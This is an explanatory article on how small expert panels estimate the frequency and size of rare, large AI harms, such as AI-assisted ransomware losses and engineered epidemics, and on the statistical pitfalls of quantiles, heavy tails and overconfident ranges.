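# Estimating the size of rare, large AI harms from a few experts' judgment

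## What is asked when a few experts estimate a rare, large AI harm?

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for turning a person's knowledge into numbers, usually a probability distribution. Risk analysts use it when they need to estimate something that has happened too rarely to provide enough data. Nuclear power is the classic case. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that split a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, assigned a probability to each and combined them into an estimate for the whole (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). Researchers have recently begun asking specialists similar questions about harms from AI. Some of those harms could be very large, hardly any have a usable loss record, and a panel often has fewer than ten members.

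One such question is how much money small and medium-sized firms will lose in a year to ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) if the attackers have AI to help them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) put a version of it to nine cybersecurity experts, the ransomware panel, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. The attackers in the scenario are at the middle level of a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the best state hackers.

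Police forces, government agencies and security vendors publish figures on ransomware losses, and Murray and colleagues used such figures for their baseline, the level of loss without AI. But most of those statistics cover the two or three years before the study, when few attackers used AI and the available models were much weaker. In May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o could solve 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-contest problems. By the time of the study, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 solved about 60%.

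Waiting for newer data would only partly help, because the researchers want to know what losses would follow if attackers had a system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. At the harder levels, no such system existed yet. Data on realised harm that can be tied directly to the use of AI is also scarce, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper that sets out the method.

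A record with no events can still be informative. The method paper gives the example of biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk. If thirty years had passed without some kind of attack, a yearly chance of 10% would look unlikely, because it would produce such a record only about 4% of the time. This bound limits how often attacks happen but not how many people one would kill. It also assumes that the rate stays constant, and AI might change it.

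### Frequency, magnitude and their product

Frequency is how often a harm happens. Magnitude, or severity, is how large it is when it does, in deaths, money or another unit. Expected harm is the product of the two, and it is the average one would see over a very long run of identical years. The SaferAI method splits frequency further, into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year and the chance that an attempt succeeds. With invented numbers:

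100 gangs × 20 attempts a year × 5% success × $600,000 per success = $60 million a year

FAIR, an older framework for pricing cyber risk, splits risk in much the same way, into the frequency of threats, the vulnerability of the target and the size of the loss.

The factors are kept apart because very different risks can have the same product. An attack on a power grid with a 1% chance each year and a cost of $6 billion also has an expected harm of $60 million a year. The ransomware losses would appear in every annual survey, but 82% of twenty-year periods would contain no grid attack, and an analyst who looked only at the record of such a period would put the attack's cost at zero. Aviation regulators define the magnitude in words and limit the frequency. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once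 per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

Multiplying averages is safe only if the factors are independent. An expert might think it equally likely that AI changes little, leaving 100 successful attacks a year at $600,000 each, or that it raises both numbers, to 300 attacks at $1.8 million each. The two cases come to $60 million and $540 million, so the expected harm is $300 million a year. If the expert instead reports an average number of attacks (200) and an average cost per attack ($1.2 million), and somebody else multiplies them, the result is $240 million, which is a fifth too low even though both averages are correct.

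### Quantiles and heavy tails

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible size of loss, so it shows how the losses spread, which an average of $600,000 per attack does not. Here is a distribution for 100 successful attacks that would produce that average.

| Attacks | Loss in each | Combined loss | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $25,000 | $1.5 million | 2.5% |
| 25 | $100,000 | $2.5 million | 4% |
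| 10 | $500,000 | $5 million | 8% |
| 4 | $4 million | $16 million | 27% |
| 1 | $35 million | $35 million | 58% |

A quantile, or percentile, is the value that a quantity falls at or below with a stated probability. In the table, the 50th percentile, or median, is $25,000, and the 95th percentile is $500,000. An exceedance probability is the probability of a loss greater than a given amount, which is 5% for $1 million and 1% for $10 million. Experts may find one form easier to answer than the other, but a full set of quantiles determines the exceedance probabilities, and vice versa.

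The average in this table lies above the 95th percentile. Most attacks do little damage, and one attack in a hundred accounts for more than half of the harm. If that one attack cost $70 million instead of $35 million, the average would rise from $600,000 to $950,000, but the median and the 95th percentile would not change. An expert could therefore estimate every percentile up to the 95th perfectly and still leave the expected harm almost undetermined. Whoever runs the panel has to estimate the top 5% by fitting a curve or asking further questions.

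Distributions of this kind have a heavy tail, meaning that the upper end thins so slowly that rare extreme events supply much of the expected harm. If the probability of a loss above $1 million is 5%, and each tenfold increase in size makes a loss ten times rarer, the probability is 0.5% above $10 million and 0.05% above $100 million. The probability of a loss above size *x* is then $50,000 divided by *x*, and each tenfold range of losses above $1 million adds $50,000 × ln 10, or about $115,000, to the average. Losses between $1 million and $10 million add that amount, as do losses between $10 million and $100 million, and the sum grows without end unless something caps the largest possible loss. An exponential tail, which is thin, could have the same 95th percentile of $1 million, but it would put the chance of exceeding $10 million at about one in ten trillion, so larger losses could be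 ignored.

### Variation between events and uncertainty about the average

A distribution can describe how much ransomware attacks vary in size or how unsure an expert is about the average cost of an attack. Confusing the two can change an answer by a factor of ten. Attacks would still vary even if the expert knew everything about ransomware, whereas more data would narrow the expert's doubt about the average. Risk analysts call the variation aleatory uncertainty and the doubt epistemic uncertainty.

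An expert asked for the 95th percentile of the loss from an attack could honestly give two very different answers based on the same beliefs. Suppose the expert thinks that 94 of every 100 victims restore their files from backups and lose $20,000, while the other 6 lose $1 million. The average loss is then about $79,000. The expert is unsure of the 6, but is 90% confident that the true number is between 4 and 9, with a 5% chance that it is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. The expert's 90% range for the average loss is therefore $59,000 to $108,000. If the question is about a single attack, the 95th percentile is $1 million, because about 6% of attacks cost that much. If it is about the average loss across attacks, the 95th percentile is $108,000.

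The figure for single events is not always the higher one. If only 3 victims in 100 lost $1 million, the 95th percentile for a single attack would drop to $20,000, well below the average of $49,000. For very rare harms, the percentile is usually below the average. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, the 95th percentile of the yearly loss is zero no matter how many people it would kill, so a panel that reported only that percentile would give no information about the size of the harm.

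Both kinds of claim appear in the SaferAI method paper. Its abstract describes results of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages", which concern what might happen in a year. The introduction gives a different example, that one could be 90% confident that the *expected* annual damage exceeds $1 billion, which concerns an average and how well anyone knows it. Murray and colleagues say in one place that they run simulations to capture the natural variation of outcomes, and in another that the distributions they feed into those simulations represent the experts' uncertainty about each factor. In the ransomware study, the output is expected yearly damage, with a spread that reflects how unsure the experts are, so the top of that spread is not the loss in a bad year. Confusing the two may be a small mistake when there are hundreds of attacks a year, because individual losses average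 out, though more slowly with a heavy tail, but no such averaging happens with a single catastrophe.

So a usable question has to specify the unit of harm, the period, the assumed level of AI capability, and whether the expert should estimate the harm from one event, one year's total or a long-run average. The first version of the ransomware question above specified only some of these.

### Why the panels are small

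Few people know both AI and the field in which the harm would occur. The SaferAI method paper gives this shortage as its reason for trying language models as substitute estimators. A cybersecurity specialist may know how a ransomware gang operates but have little idea what follows from a given benchmark score, while an AI researcher may understand the score but know little about the gang. Jackson and colleagues' workshop on the technical foundations of AI risk modelling had 22 participants to cover AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic modelling and governance.

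The work also takes a long time. Each member of the ransomware panel estimated the scenario's risk factors, from the number of attackers to the damage per attack, then again at each level of AI capability. Every estimate required three numbers, a best guess and the two ends of an interval. The panel did this in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Murray and colleagues modelled nine cyber scenarios but took only this one to a human panel.

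The effort of collecting expert judgments affects what researchers ask as well as how many people they ask. Murray and colleagues considered using attack trees, diagrams that trace every route an intruder could take through a particular network, but rejected them partly because it might be impossible to collect all the judgments needed. Instead, they used a standard catalogue of attack steps and asked for a single probability of success per step, even where an attacker would repeat the step several times and get better at it. They acknowledge that this trades accuracy for simplicity. With more experts, they could have divided more detailed questions among several groups.

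### Who wants the numbers

Murray and colleagues say such estimates could be useful to security teams deciding what to fix, designers of AI tests, AI companies deciding whether to release a model, and regulators who want to set limits in terms of harm. But they advise against using their own exact figures for decisions at this stage. Jackson and colleagues report that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments AI developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit already call for assessments of large-scale risk, but mostly don't specify the method.

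The most explicit request is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which covers models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT. Its safety and security chapter concerns "systemic" risks, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Measure 3.4, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, says signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk", which correspond to frequency and magnitude. Signatories can give a score such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers, but a probability distribution or a matrix that pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros is also acceptable. The measure does not specify whether the figure in euros should be the typical loss, the average or the loss in a bad year.

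Other parts of the chapter allow expert judgment. Measure 3.1 lists expert interviews and panels among the ways to gather evidence. Under Measure 1.1, companies must estimate when their models will reach the next tier of risk, and they may use probability distributions and pooled forecasts. Under Measure 4.1, which covers whether a risk is acceptable, the tiers are based on what a model can do and may also include risk estimates. Companies must leave a safety margin that takes account of, among other things, the past accuracy of similar assessments, but no such record exists for a harm that has never occurred.

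The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It published the text on 10 July 2025, and it and the AI Board of member states have since confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. The Act's duties bind providers whether or not they sign. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their specific obligations.

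*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the governance institute GovAI, finds that providers have wide discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risk, and that differences in methods, baselines and formats make their results hard to compare. Two companies could both report a "95th percentile" of harm but refer to quantities as far apart as the $108,000 and the $1 million in the example above.

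## How have expert panels estimated AI harms so far?

Since the start of 2025, at least three studies have used expert panels to quantify large AI harms. The ransomware panel estimated the separate parts of a yearly loss in dollars. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland assembled a panel of 272, which estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years. A third panel estimated the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Only the ransomware study estimates the size of a harm, and it covers only one kind of crime against one kind of firm.

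### The ransomware panel

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts who had an established record in the field or had taken part in similar studies, and nine accepted. The researchers call this a convenience sample, meaning it consists of whoever was available and willing.

The scenario was narrow. A gang of about ten people with about $1 million in resources attacks a firm with 75 to 250 employees that earns $10 million to $50 million a year. The gang gets in through a flaw in a public-facing web application, copies the firm's data and then encrypts it, so it can demand money for unlocking the files and for keeping them private. It demands an average ransom of about $100,000.

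The baseline for each risk factor assumes that attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve even the easiest benchmark task in the study. Good data for the baseline was hard to find because criminals seldom publish anything about their failures, victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and hardly anyone records how often each step of an attack succeeds. A cybersecurity expert reviewed the baseline model, and the researchers usually accepted the changes that reviewers suggested. The panel then estimated uplift, which is the increase in a risk factor when an attacker has AI help.

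Some of the ten risk factors are quantities: the number of gangs, the attempts each makes in a year and the damage from a successful attack. The rest are probabilities that a gang succeeds at a particular step, such as getting into the network or moving from one computer to another. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts what intruders do into 14 "tactics". In the model, an attack succeeds only if every step does. Each expert therefore estimated the chance of success at a step assuming that the previous step had worked, and the researchers multiplied the answers. As a result, a modest improvement at every step can make a large difference. For example, raising the chance of success at each of five steps from 80% to 90% raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds from 33% to 59%. To save time, the researchers left out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time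 without AI.

The panel answered each question at five levels of AI capability. The hardest benchmark task the AI could solve defined each level, and the experts had to assume that it could also solve all the easier ones. For some factors, the researchers used tasks from Cybench, which ranks its hacking problems by how long the fastest human team took. For others, they used BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. BountyBench has no reliable difficulty ranking, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the result. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, such as talking an employee into giving up a password.

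Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the two ends of an interval, a level of confidence that the truth lay between those ends, and written reasons. This format comes from the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which also prescribes the two rounds with a discussion in between and uses a formula to average the estimates. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, led the ransomware experts' online discussion. The researchers say that a process like this takes weeks or months of the experts' time.

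To estimate a yearly loss from 50 answers, the researchers fitted a curve to each estimate and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which builds up a distribution from repeated random draws. The program picked one of the nine experts at random, giving each equal weight, then drew a value for each factor from that expert's curves and multiplied the values. It repeated this many times. Because each total came from a single expert, the program never combined one person's high estimate of the number of gangs with another's low estimate of the damage.

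### What the nine experts answered

The experts differed far more on the quantities than on the probabilities, but this may have little to do with what they knew. The closer agreement on probabilities could come partly from the scale, because a probability can't exceed 100%, as Murray and colleagues point out. If a step succeeds 60% of the time without AI, AI can raise its success rate by at most two thirds. The quantities have no such ceiling, so one expert can expect twice as many gangs while another expects twenty times as many.

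The experts' estimates of the quantities also spread further apart as the AI became more capable, while the spread of their probability estimates stayed about the same. The ceiling could again explain some of this. A more substantive reason is that experts can compare the lower capability levels with existing systems, but have to imagine what criminals would do with a system that could solve the hardest tasks.

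When the researchers simulated the total yearly loss, the mean lay above the middle half of the distribution, so at least three quarters of the simulated totals were below the mean. Either disagreement among the experts or uncertainty they all share could produce this result. Suppose that eight experts expect a yearly loss of $100 million and the ninth expects $5 billion. The mean is about $644 million, but without the ninth expert it would be $100 million. Alternatively, all nine might agree that the loss will probably be moderate but could be enormous. In the first case, the next step is to find out what the ninth expert knows or has misunderstood. In the second, the panel needs to study the extreme losses in more detail.

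The tail of the simulated distribution grew heavier at higher levels of capability. But the experts gave a best guess for the average damage per attack and a range around it, without separately estimating the size of the worst attacks. They had to allow for rare disasters in their heads. Murray and colleagues think modelling these disasters separately would probably be more accurate.

Some individual answers were odd. One expert estimated a factor at only a third of its baseline, which taken literally means that AI would make the attackers much worse off. Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert ignored the baseline, though the expert may instead have thought it was wrong. Another expert gave the same estimates for a factor at all five levels, which would mean that it makes no difference whether the AI can solve the easiest task or the hardest. The experts had to make 50 estimates twice,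 so some of these answers could be due to fatigue.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as one might expect of people who know that well-informed colleagues disagree. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranges always widened with distance, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations varied widely between experts, from 0.08 to 0.8, and averaged 0.38. They don't show who was right, since the group's average could be far from the truth.

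### How old the capability levels are

Murray and colleagues report results for two levels of AI. "State of the art" means the best systems in October 2025, and "saturated" means AI that can solve the hardest tasks the study used. Placing real systems on these scales took some guesswork. The best BountyBench result the researchers knew of came from OpenAI's Codex running the o3 model, which detected five of the flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

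That result was already out of date, because the BountyBench leaderboard didn't include newer models. For Cybench, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they give its score as 48%, 55% and 60% in different places.

Models have since improved a great deal. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports a score of about 100% on Cybench, although the model had 30 attempts at each task and the ransomware study assumes a single attempt. For the factors that depend on Cybench, the saturated level probably now better describes what attackers could have. Treating the "state of the art" results as current will therefore underestimate the losses that the panel's answers imply.

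### The probability of a catastrophe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) took a much broader approach in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, covering 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. They used the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates over repeated rounds and receive anonymous feedback between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of severity to show how likely each level was over the next five years.

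The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and privacy. The levels for deaths and money are as follows.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
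| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

The survey's severity levels leave a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic level to start at $10 billion, but learned in a trial with six experts that some risks already cost more than that each year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion and left the level below unchanged rather than add a sixth level, which would have made the survey harder to answer.

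On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. In a second scenario, with "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five risks stayed above 10% and none of the 24 fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues described these efforts briefly and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

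These numbers give the probability of passing a threshold, but not the size of the harm beyond it. If an expert gives a 20% chance of a catastrophic financial loss, a loss of $100 billion would add $20 billion to the expected harm, while a loss of $10 trillion would add $2 trillion. The probability of reaching the top level doesn't even imply a minimum number of dollars or deaths, because a risk can also reach that level through, say, a global collapse of democracy. The thresholds for different harms may not be equally bad. Dividing $100 billion by a million deaths gives $100,000 per death, so a risk can reach the top level through financial loss long before it does through deaths.

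The period over which harm is counted is also ambiguous. One panel member wrote that, even with pragmatic measures, it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year. Over five years this adds up to $100 billion, which reaches the threshold for catastrophe, but the cost for a single year falls into the gap below that threshold.

There is also no simple way to combine the 18 probabilities. If each risk had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if all 18 were the same event. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how the risks were related, and they warn against concluding that the experts think a catastrophe is likely. Some of the risks clearly overlap, because AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

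### Who was on the large panel

The panel of 272 was much larger than the panel of nine, but only some of its members contributed to each estimate, from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and from colleagues' suggestions, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey, almost the same rate as the smaller panel's nine out of 43. The others came through targeted outreach and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. To qualify, they needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

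Saeri and colleagues give several reasons why the panel's probabilities might be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and those who rate only their own fields may be particularly worried about risks in those fields. Earlier studies have found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. A larger panel would not correct this if its members came from the same circles. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, reflects how much the average might vary with a different panel of similar people. It doesn't account for the possibility that such people are too worried in general.

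Other forecasts give only a rough check. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier forecasting tournaments whose estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths instead of one million. Because the thresholds differ so much, we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from disagreement about AI.

### The biological risk panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's answer was 0.3%, or about once in 330 years. The median rose to 1.5%, or about once in 67 years, when experts were asked to assume that an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving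 laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4% when they were also asked to assume safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

Most of the experts thought that AI would reach this level only after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, the model had already reached it. The experts were badly wrong about the timing, but the 1.5% estimate didn't depend directly on their timelines because the question was conditional on AI reaching this level. The ransomware panel's questions have the same advantage. However, somebody who pictures such a system in the 2030s may also picture better vaccines or stricter laws, and might have given a different answer for 2025.

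This threshold counts only deaths, so it gives a minimum for the expected death toll. A 1.5% annual chance of more than 100,000 deaths means an expected toll of at least 1,500 a year. If epidemics of this kind killed 10 million people on average, the expected toll would be 150,000 a year, a hundred times higher, even though the panel's answers would be the same.

Other researchers have tried to quantify the steps that lead to such an epidemic. In 2025, Luca Righetti and John Halstead estimated how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. Murray and colleagues describe this work in their method paper.

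### Splitting a harm into factors or asking for the total

The simulation calculated how much money firms would lose to ransomware in a year, so the ransomware panel didn't have to estimate that total. The other two panels estimated the probability of the final outcome directly. Neither approach is clearly better for every harm.

The main argument for splitting an estimate into parts is that people may know more about the parts than about the whole. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested this in *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?* (1994). In experiments with 280 people, splitting a quantity into factors and multiplying them made estimates more accurate when the quantity was extreme and uncertain. For other quantities, it often made estimates less accurate. Large AI harms are extreme and uncertain, so this result favours splitting. But the experiments used questions with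 known answers, and we can't safely assume that the result also holds for ransomware attacks using an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

Experts also may not know the parts of a ransomware loss better than the total. Data on the parts is scarce, while published figures give some evidence of total losses, though they often disagree widely. Splitting the estimate seems most useful where specialists have direct experience of a factor, such as the chance that an intruder already inside a small firm's network can reach its backups.

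Splitting also makes it easier to see why experts disagree. Two experts could both expect a loss of $500 million, one because AI brings in many more gangs and the other because each attack does more damage. These beliefs would require different defences, and only separate estimates would reveal them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts in the larger Delphi study may have had different routes to catastrophe in mind when they rated the same risk. Written comments help somewhat, but they don't show how much of a 20% probability comes from each route.

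Separate estimates are also easier to check later. If a panel predicts that attacks will increase tenfold but their number hardly changes, the researchers know which part of the model to fix. Murray and colleagues also argue that a step-by-step model can identify bottlenecks, such as a single AI capability that makes a route to harm possible. Developers could then concentrate their safeguards on that capability.

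However, multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If an expert overestimates each of ten factors by 50%, the total is 58 times too high. If the errors are the same size but in random directions, they partly cancel, and the total is typically off by a factor of 3.6. An expert who estimates the total directly makes only one error, though it may be large.

Fifty separate ranges also don't show whether the factors rise and fall together. The ransomware study partly addresses this by fixing the level of AI capability and making each step conditional on the one before. Drawing all the factors from the same expert also preserves that person's general optimism or pessimism. But if an expert's uncertainties about the number of attacks and the damage are linked, and the simulation draws the two separately, the average comes out too low, as in the earlier example where $300 million became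 $240 million.

The biggest limitation of a model made of steps is that it includes only the routes somebody has written down. Murray and colleagues often had to narrow their nine cyber scenarios to make the estimates more accurate, so the nine don't add up to the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. They also say that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different method. A kind of attack that nobody has yet attempted has a baseline of zero, and multiplying that baseline by any factor still gives zero. An expert who estimates the total can at least leave some room for unforeseen attacks.

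Some harms may not break down into a sensible sequence of steps. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues do not claim that their approach works for diffuse harms that build up through many knock-on effects, such as labour market disruption. The larger Delphi study could include inequality and the concentration of power because its experts estimated only the result.

Researchers can also split a harm into fewer parts. One proposal, which Murray and colleagues attribute to Wisakanto and colleagues, uses three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. If these were 50%, 10% and 20%, multiplying them would give 1%. Answering three questions per risk would be far less work than answering fifty, but the third probability then has to cover everything from the first break-in to the final financial losses. Rodriguez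 and colleagues instead drew on more than 12,000 real incidents and asked experts which steps take up at least 10% of an attacker's resources, then measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps.

The most informative option would be to ask the same experts for both the factors and the total. Suppose an expert's factors multiply to $5 billion a year, but the expert's direct estimate of annual losses is $500 million. At least one answer must be wrong, and the expert can look for the mistake without waiting for data on AI-assisted ransomware. If the two answers matched, both could still be wrong.

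## How do experts state quantiles, and how often are their ranges too narrow?

A researcher who wants an expert's distribution can fix a probability and ask for the value, or fix a value and ask for the probability. Suppose the question is how much firms with 75 to 250 employees will lose in total to ransomware next year if gangs have an AI system that can solve every task in Cybench. In the first form, the researcher asks what total the losses have a 5% chance of exceeding, and the expert answers $2.1 billion, which is the expert's 95th percentile. In the second form, the researcher asks how likely the losses are to exceed $1 billion, and the same expert answers 22%. The choice of form matters a good deal with real people, although a perfectly consistent expert would describe the same distribution either way.

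When a catastrophe is so rare that the 95th percentile of the yearly loss is zero, only the second form works. The biological risk panel used this form. Percentiles become useful again once the expert assumes the catastrophe has happened.

### What the expert has to answer

Here are the ransomware expert's beliefs in four formats. The numbers are invented, but they all come from the same distribution.

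| Format | Answers |
|---|---|
| Percentiles | 5th: $117 million; 50th: $500 million; 95th: $2.1 billion |
| Halving | Median: $500 million; quartiles: $275 million and $910 million |
| Four-step question | Lowest: $200 million; highest: $1.25 billion; best guess: $500 million; confidence: 70% |
| Fixed values | 22% chance of more than $1 billion; 6% chance of more than $2 billion |

Asking for percentiles is the quickest method, but the expert has to judge directly what a 5% chance amounts to. Halving avoids this. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes how it works in the SHELF protocol. The expert starts with a range so wide that a value outside it would be very surprising, then gives the median, which the loss is equally likely to be above or below, and then the quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. SHELF stops there, but an expert could keep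 halving the upper part, at $1.4 billion, $1.9 billion and $2.6 billion, to get just past the 95th percentile. Each step only requires judging even odds, but for the last one the expert has to imagine a year in which losses have already passed $1.9 billion, and any mistake at one step affects all the later ones.

The ransomware panel answered the four-step question, in which experts state how confident they are in their range instead of aiming for a confidence level set in advance.

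"Best guess" is ambiguous when large losses skew the distribution. For the expert in the table, the most likely loss is about $230 million, the median is $500 million and the average is about $740 million. Murray and colleagues treat the best guess as the most likely value. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* reports that researchers often treat it as the median in the three-step format, which omits the confidence rating. If this expert gives the most likely value and the researcher reads it as the median, the researcher's median will be less than half the expert's.

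When the researcher fixes the values, they can divide all possible losses into intervals and ask the expert to assign each one a probability, with the total adding up to 100%. Haran tested this format in a Carnegie Mellon University dissertation, using an experiment where the same people answered in several formats. Ranges calculated from their interval probabilities contained the true value significantly more often than ranges they stated directly as 90% intervals or as 5th and 95th percentiles.

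The choice of intervals also affects the answers, because people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see. O'Hagan asked people on a training course how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. Those who saw "less than 60" as a single category gave it 7.7% on average, while those who saw it split into two gave the two parts 10.4% in total. The sample was small, but splitting "more than $10 billion" in two might raise the probability that experts give to an extreme loss. This tendency could also explain part of Haran's result, because spreading probability evenly widens ranges even if the expert hasn't thought harder about the extremes.

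### Rescaling a range from 70% to 90%

One expert may give a range with 70% confidence and another with 90%, so researchers rescale the ranges before they compare them. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, stretched each side of the range in proportion to the confidence. To go from 70% to 90%, the calculation is:

new lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 90/70

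new highest = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 90/70

For the expert in the table, this rule widens the range from $200 million–$1.25 billion to $114 million–$1.46 billion. But the new upper end is still almost a third below the expert's actual 95th percentile of $2.1 billion.

The rule fails here because it assumes that each further percentage point of confidence needs the same extra width. For most distributions, the width needed grows towards the ends, where probability is thinner. With a bell curve, going from 70% to 90% confidence requires widening the range by a factor of 1.59, but the rule gives 1.29. The rule also implies that a 100% range exists. In this example it would end at $1.57 billion, although the expert sees about a 10% chance of a larger loss. At the lower end, the rule can produce impossible values. If the expert had given the same range with 50% confidence, the adjusted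 range would start at a loss of minus $40 million.

Rescaling also assumes that the stated confidence is accurate. If an expert's "70%" ranges contain the truth only half the time, the rescaled 90% range will be too narrow, even if the shape of the curve is right. Murray and colleagues fit a curve to the stated confidence instead of stretching the range. This avoids the proportional rule but still relies on the stated confidence being accurate.

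### How often the truth falls outside

People's 90% ranges typically contain the truth only about 50% of the time, according to McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*. Researchers call this overconfidence. If the misses fall equally on both sides, the truth exceeds the stated 95th percentile in 25% of cases instead of 5%. A regulator who expects annual losses to exceed the stated 95th percentile one year in twenty would see that happen about one year in four.

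Ranges are too narrow partly because of how people are asked for them. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked people for numbers such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. People were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% range than when they gave the two ends separately, as a value they were 90% sure the truth was above and a value they were 90% sure it was below. The two requests are logically the same. In one comparison cited in the LessWrong forum post *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, single 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time, and ranges built from separate ends contained it 57% of the time. Soll and Klayman suggest that people recall more varied evidence when they think about each end on its own. Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen (2005) tested this by asking some people for only a lower end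 and others for only an upper end. Combining the two groups' answers gave a wider range than when people had to supply both ends.

Whether ranges are too narrow also depends on the confidence level. David Budescu and Ning Du (2007) found that 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges about right and 50% ranges too wide. A researcher could therefore ask for 70% ranges, which people seem able to judge, and calculate the 95th percentile from them. The estimate would then depend on the rule used for the calculation.

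*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) is the main test of the four-step question with specialists. Two groups of epidemiologists and public health experts (21 and 24 people) predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted numbers of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, with a margin of error from about 60% to 77%. In two of the studies, the four-step question produced less overconfidence than a three-point version in which the researchers set the confidence level. The difference was moderate, at 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 1.18. The four-step question therefore probably reduces overconfidence, but these studies are too imprecise to show whether the reduction is small or large.

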